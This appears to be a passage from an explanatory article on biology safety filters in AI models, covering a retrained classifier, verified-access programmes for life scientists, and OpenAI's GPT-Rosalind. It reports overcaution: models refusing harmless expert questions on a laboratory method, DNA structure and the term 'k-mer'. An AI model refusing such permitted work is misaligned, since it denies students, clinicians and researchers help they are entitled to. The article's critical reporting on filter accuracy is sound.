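On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It had rewritten the rules on what the filter should block and described harmless uses in much more detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then used these rules to produce new training examples, as it had for earlier filters, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now get through, as should more of doctors' clinical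 questions.

Thin coverage was part of the reason Anthropic chose a broad filter. A more accurate filter wasn't ready, and it needed better rules and new examples. The refusals in June don't show a lack of data on their own, because Anthropic meant to block nearly everything.

The update isn't a clean test, however, because Anthropic changed the rules and the examples together, and perhaps the threshold as well. Part of the 85 per cent may come from permitting subjects it had previously chosen to block. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it published no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter now misses more. Okonkwo and colleagues' questions would make a good independent check and would take little effort to run again.

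The experts also had a limited role, as Anthropic describes it. They commented on the rules, but Anthropic doesn't mention them writing or labelling requests. Their comments seem to have been enough for everyday and educational questions, which a model can easily imitate. It is unclear whether they would be enough for a virologist's questions, because Anthropic's policy still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and requests in those fields now go to Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

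### Opus 5.5 and a laboratory method

Harmless expert-level requests still triggered filters after the update, and on a model other than Fable. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), published on 24 September, reports a small comparison by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. Laboratories use this method to remove human DNA so that any microbes' genetic material is easier to find.

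Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. Quick gave Opus 5 75 per cent and the best runs of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85. The scores are weak evidence of which model is best at biology, because they come from a single question that Quick also wrote. They do come from a specialist's routine question, which one version of Claude answered and the next refused.

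In the notice, Anthropic again gave greater capability as the reason for stronger safeguards, this time for Opus 5.5, and explained that these could flag work close to biological research. But the question was about a diagnostic method, and a filter with good coverage of the field should have handled it easily.

Constantinides also recalls that in a single week before Fable 5, Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "*k*-mer", a basic term for a short stretch of genetic sequence, while freely discussing the genomes of disease-causing viruses. This is close to the complaint that first raised this subject. Strictness alone wouldn't explain that pattern, though this is one user's recollection, and discussing a virus's genome isn't necessarily dangerous.

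### Access for vetted biologists

Anthropic's main answer for professional biologists has been verified access, as it was for security teams. Mythos 5 went first to cyber defenders, with the cyber filter lifted. At the launch, Anthropic also announced that a small number of life scientists would get the same model with the biology and chemistry filters removed but the cyber filter still in place.

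This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals versions of Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the safeguards of Mythos 5.1, released in September, are designed to support work in security and the life sciences. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* described the programme as invitation-only at that point. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now says researchers can apply.

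OpenAI built a separate model for the purpose, GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for life sciences research that only vetted organisations can use. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two extensions of access. One sponsors access for developers who build defences such as disease surveillance and DNA order screening. The other opens the model to selected US government and allied teams with approved public-health or biodefence missions, for work such as planning outbreak responses.

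The first partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, is to use the model to assess suspicious sequences. A filter that blocked alarming biology would make that job impossible, because those are the sequences the company needs to examine.

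OpenAI's scheme for government teams could cover researchers like the CDC's if their agency had arranged access before the outbreak. A student who wants to understand Ebola, or a hospital scientist with one question about a method, is unlikely to go through verification, so what they get still depends on the accuracy of the public filter. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers whose work Claude blocks to keep a backup model.

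As in cyber security, verified access leaves the public filter unchanged, but another policy that came with Fable 5 might improve it. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. It says it won't train new Claude models on the data, but will use the records to help find and reduce mistaken blocks. The records include biologists' questions that the filter wrongly blocked. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these questions become training examples for the next filter, or whether a biologist reviews them first.
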